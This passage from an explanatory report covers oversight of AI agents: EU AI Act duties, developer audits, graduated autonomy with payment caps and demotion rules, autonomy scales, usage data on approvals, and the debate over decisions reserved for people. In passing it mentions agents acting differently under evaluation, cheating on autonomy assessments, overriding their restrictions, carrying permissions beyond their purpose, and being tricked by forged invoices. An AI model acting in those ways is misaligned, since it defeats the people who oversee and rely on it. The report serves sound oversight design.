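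The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and interpret its output. They must also be able to reject or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office would probably not meet this standard if it gave a clerk a stop button but no time to read the files.

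The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, and lenders that check people's credit, must assess the effects on people's rights before using the system. A deployer can also become a provider. For example, a benefits office that sets up a general-purpose agent to decide claims may have the duties of both.

For uses in these three areas, the Act lets providers check their own compliance before they put a system on the market, without an outside assessor. Public authorities can inspect the documents afterwards and order corrections. Self-assessment is cheaper and faster than outside approval, but the first independent check may come only after the agent has harmed someone.

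These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July moved the start date for the uses in the table from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies need. It also leaves more than a year in which an organisation can introduce a benefits or credit agent without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although data protection law and sector rules still apply.

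### What an audit of a developer can show

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by the same date, each company will also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

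The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, adds that the agreement behind the commitments creates no public authority with guaranteed access or the power to punish companies that don't comply. An auditor could therefore find a serious problem that no one has a duty to fix.

Even a thorough audit of a model's developer would not show that a particular bank's agent is safe. Suppose two companies use the same model, but one lets it draft payments for a clerk and the other lets it send any amount to any account. The developer's audit would be identical for both, but a forged invoice could cost the second company far more. The developer's auditor would not normally examine either company's permissions, supplier database or staffing.

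The audit could still support part of an operator's safety case, for example by confirming that the developer tests new versions for dishonest behaviour and tells customers about changes. To use it that way, the operator would need to know which model version the auditor examined, what access the auditor had, and whether the auditor tested the controls or only read documents describing them.

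## When should an agent get more authority, and which decisions should stay with people?

A safety case covers one stated use, so an operator that wants its agent to do more needs new evidence. One way to collect it is graduated autonomy, in which the operator widens the agent's authority in steps as evidence accumulates and narrows it after failures. This suits decisions that an agent could be allowed to make once it is reliable enough, but some people argue that certain decisions should stay with humans however reliable agents become.

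### Widening authority in steps

The invoice agent could start by running alongside the clerks without affecting anything. It would then give advice, act where staff can undo its mistakes, and finally make payments under a cap that rises in stages.

| Step | What the agent does | Evidence needed first | What sends it back a step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run alongside | Records what it would do | Tests showing that it can't reach the payment system | It finds a way to affect real payments |
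| Advise | Recommends, and a clerk decides | Few serious errors on live invoices and planted forgeries | Clerks start to accept planted errors |
| Act reversibly | Corrects records and holds suspicious payments | Sound advice, and a drill in which staff undid its changes | Staff can't undo a change |
| Act within wider caps | Pays invoices up to a limit | Good results on payments of that size and type, with working caps and a working stop | A serious wrong payment, a new model version or a new kind of fraud |

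In the first step, the clerk decides without seeing the agent's answer, so the company can compare two independent judgements. Once the agent starts giving advice, clerks tend to agree with it (automation bias), which weakens the comparison. The company could therefore hide the advice on a random tenth of invoices.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a formal rule for giving an agent more authority, applied to each of its skills separately. The rate at which people correct the agent's work must be lower than it was three review periods earlier and below a set limit, and a person must authorise the change. If a validated quality score exists, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it. Demotion is automatic when quality falls.

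Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may only mean that reviewers have stopped checking, so they recommend planting errors from time to time. Taken literally, their first condition would also block the promotion of an agent that needed no corrections in either period, because a perfect record can't improve. Their small trial measured the quality of an AI system's answers, not whether the promotion rule prevents unsafe agents from being promoted.

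Giving an agent a separate level of authority for each skill prevents a good record in easy work from unlocking harder work. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent may assess potential customers on its own but only shadow the person who negotiates the contract. Large refunds need approval whatever the agent's record elsewhere. Only a person can raise a level, but a fixed program can lower one after a severe failure. *Soei* (2026) proposes similar automatic demotion for coding agents, for example when a model upgrade worsens their results.

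The operator has to decide how many errors should trigger a demotion. Suppose the company accepts one minor error per 1,000 payments and demotes the agent if it makes three or more in 1,000. An agent that exactly meets the standard would still lose its authority by chance about 8% of the time. An agent that makes five times as many errors would lose it about 88% of the time. That may be acceptable for minor errors, since a needless demotion only takes up some clerks' time. A single large payment to a forger should be enough to demote the agent.

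Authority may also need to shrink when the agent has done nothing wrong. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to present conditions. A trading agent's test results from calm markets remain valid during a crash, but they no longer show that the agent is safe. Shajari's software would then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or let it only make recommendations. The software also rechecks waiting orders, so approval under the old limits isn't enough for an order to be executed after the limits fall.

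Shajari tested this approach with a simulated broker. The test shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent losses. A market crash could also send many agents' decisions to people at once, when those people are already busy, so a firm would need spare staff or a plan to trade less.

### What autonomy scales measure

Several published scales rank systems by autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation used for cars are a later example.

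Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The Mills Review of British retail finance uses almost the same five roles. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, instead look at how much of the program the model controls. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) scores an agent's code for possible impact and human oversight. It also compares other scales, including one based on task length.

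| Scale | What it measures | Lowest level | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's involvement | The user directs every action | The user can only watch or switch the agent off |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | The model's output doesn't affect what the program does next | The model writes and runs new code |
| Task length | How hard a task the system can complete | A few minutes of human work | A day or more of human work |

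The last scale measures capability, which Feng and colleagues treat as separate from autonomy. Autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a simple one run unattended.

None of these three scales measures how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that can pay $100 without approval could be at the same level on each scale as one that can pay $10,000, so a company that sets its safeguards by level alone would treat them the same way.

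Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed. To find an agent's level, an assessor would first let it attempt tasks alone, then add human help until it succeeded often enough. This finds the least help the agent needs but, as with other task scores, an agent could get a higher level by cheating.

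### From a $100 cap to a $10,000 cap

Suppose the invoice agent has made 10,000 payments in a year without an error, under a cap of $100. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate is probably below 0.03%. The company now wants to raise the cap to $10,000.

Raising the cap would increase the possible losses even if the error rate stayed the same. If each error cost the full cap, the upper limit on the average loss would rise from 3 cents a payment to $3. To bring it back to 3 cents, the agent would need to make a million payments without an error, which would take 100 years at the present pace. At 40 payments a day, an agent that got every payment wrong could lose $4,000 a day under the old cap and $400,000 under the new one, unless a cumulative cap stopped it.

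The error rate may also change, because larger invoices can involve different kinds of payment. Most bills under $100 might be for stationery or software subscriptions, with the same supplier and amount each month. Larger ones might involve deposits, foreign currencies or building work that the company pays for in stages. The agent's record contains no payments of this kind, so *n* is zero for them.

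Attackers would have more reason to try, too. Let *k* be the cost of preparing a convincing forged invoice, *s* the chance that the agent pays it and *c* the cap. A forger who asks for the full cap makes a profit on average if:

*s* × *c* > *k*

If a forgery costs $500 to prepare and the agent pays one in five, the forger receives an average of $20 per attempt under a $100 payment cap and $2,000 under a $10,000 cap. The attack becomes profitable once the cap passes $2,500. A clean record under the $100 cap might therefore only mean that nobody thought the agent was worth attacking.

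To make the attack unprofitable at $10,000, the company would have to keep the forger's success rate below 5%. If the agent rejected 60 out of 60 forged test invoices, that would be evidence of a rate below 5% for the tricks in the test. But a forger who used the same preparation against 100 companies would spend only $5 on each, so the success rate would have to be below 0.05%. Showing that would take about 6,000 test forgeries.

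The company can get better evidence before it raises the cap. If its clerks handle 2,000 invoices a year between $100 and $10,000, the agent could process the same invoices alongside them for 18 months, or 3,000 invoices in all. If it made no errors, that would put its rate of ordinary errors on such invoices below about 0.1%. The company could then raise the cap to $500 and count only payments above $100 as new evidence. If it kept the daily total at $4,000, the worst daily loss would stay the same, but it would eventually have to raise that total to allow a $10,000 payment.

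Whatever the cap, the company could still phone suppliers to confirm new or changed bank details, which also protects against tricks that nobody tested for.

### How people extend authority in practice

The largest field study so far, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), suggests that people informally give agents more freedom as they get used to them. It analyzed a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface. It also examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, including a sample of 500,000 sessions. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

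People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from a user's request to the agent's next stop.

The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns also rose, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed.

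Anthropic interprets fewer approvals and more interruptions as a change in how people supervise, not a loss of supervision. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether users interrupted at dangerous moments. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it, which would make experience seem to matter more than it does.

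Claude judged that 73% of the customers' tool calls had some human involvement, which is an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none. It judged that 0.8% were irreversible, or about 8,000 actions in the sample. People had some involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

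Nearly half of the tool calls in the study were for software engineering, and only a few per cent were for finance. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and usually restore an earlier version if it doesn't, but a bank can't test a payment by sending it. So habits that are reasonable in programming could be dangerous in finance, and the study has little data on whether people in finance behave differently.

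Authority can also spread without anyone choosing to extend it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure between people and agents. In 44 of them, permission given for one purpose extended to others, and in 28 of those the agent carried its authority into later activities. For example, an agent given access to a mailbox to find one invoice might still be using that access months later if the permission has no expiry date.

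### How much authority agents should have

In May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies took the most cautious position, advising organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks for now. Their best argument is that methods for checking agents are still immature. Standards and security tools lag behind the technology, agents may behave differently under evaluation, and controls designed for human staff don't always work on software. Waiting also avoids dependence on systems that may later prove unsafe. But low-risk tasks provide little evidence about how agents would handle higher-risk work. Running agents alongside people can provide some of that evidence, but it can't show what happens when an agent's mistakes have real effects.

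Others would give agents wide authority within automatic checks. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that an electricity network under cyber attack may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve it. It proposes that people decide beforehand what the system may do and when it must call for help, then audit its actions afterwards. Anthropic also opposes requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

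This argument, like others based on speed, doesn't apply to decisions that can wait. Yazdinejad and colleagues also describe fully independent cyber defence as largely conceptual, and note that today's defensive systems generally aren't allowed to operate physical switches or alter protective equipment without human authorisation.

A third group would keep some forms of control with people permanently. Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They reviewed research and product marketing against 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They warn that actions that seem safe individually can cause harm in combination, and that an agent that can write new code might override its restrictions.

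Mitchell and colleagues' most vivid example is from 1980, when US warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case is good evidence for independent checks and time to use them, but weaker evidence for relying on people who see only the computer's data. Mitchell and colleagues accept agents that leave people some control, so their argument wouldn't rule out an invoice agent with a fixed set of tools and a cap.

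In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to AI scientists at the Vatican, Pope Leo XIV (2026) argues on moral grounds that "certain decisions must never be delegated" (English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He says decisions that affect human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. He warns that a person on a target list or in a border database may be reduced to a data point. His principle would clearly cover an agent that selected people for detention. It is less clear whether it covers one that refuses a disability benefit, though losing an income can put a person's health at risk.

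The British government's proposal aims to keep AI under human control but does not list decisions that agents may never make. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". Governments would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must be open about risks, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve good purposes. Burnham's main concern is AI that could improve itself without human direction. These principles would probably allow an agent to make payments without approval, as long as someone could notice a problem and step in.

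### What the disagreement is about

The cyber agencies and the supporters of automatic checks both accept that evidence could establish reliability, but they disagree about whether today's evidence is good enough. Better tests and longer track records could help them agree. Researchers could also test Mitchell and colleagues' claim that risk rises with autonomy by giving the same agent different amounts of freedom on the same tasks and counting the serious failures.

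Leo XIV's objection concerns how people should treat one another, so no failure rate, however low, would resolve it. Evidence can still help show whether a given arrangement meets his standard. In Anthropic's experiment on approvals, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A person who approves detentions with that little attention would be present but would not provide effective or informed oversight.

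The camps also weigh the harm from delay and human error differently. Suppose 6,000 people claim a benefit they are entitled to. Staff take seven months and wrongly refuse 200 of them, while an agent decides at once and wrongly refuses 300. With the agent, 5,700 people would get their money seven months sooner, which adds up to 39,900 months of delay avoided. If the 100 extra people it refused each went without the benefit for ten years, they would lose 12,000 months of payments in total. The agent does better by that count, but it concentrates a severe loss on a few people, and a late payment usually does less harm than one that never comes.

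The office could combine these two options by letting the agent approve clear claims immediately and having staff decide every possible refusal. Most eligible people would then be paid quickly. The agent would wrongly approve some claims, but the office could limit this by auditing a sample of approvals. To judge any such arrangement, researchers would need to compare agents alone, staff alone and the two together on the same cases, counting the harm from delays as well as from errors.

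The last dispute is whether anyone can be accountable for a decision no person made. Yazdinejad and colleagues would hold designers, suppliers and operators responsible for the limits they set, though they concede that responsibility can become unclear when so many parties share it. Pope Leo XIV warns that giving AI systems legal personhood could leave victims facing "a faceless entity". He also wants institutions where people can challenge decisions about the use of AI and get a remedy for harm, the Associated Press reports in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

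Accountability doesn't always require a person to approve each decision. No one at Knight Capital approved the 4 million unwanted trades, but regulators fined the firm for its poor controls. Holding a company responsible afterwards can work for a payment agent, because the company can repay lost money. It works less well when the state accuses someone of fraud or takes away their liberty. That person can reasonably expect an official to consider their circumstances and give reasons, and compensation years later doesn't replace that.

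A human signature on a rushed approval doesn't guarantee accountability either. After real failures, investigators could test both approaches by checking whether they can identify someone who had the power and information to prevent the harm, and how long victims waited for a remedy.
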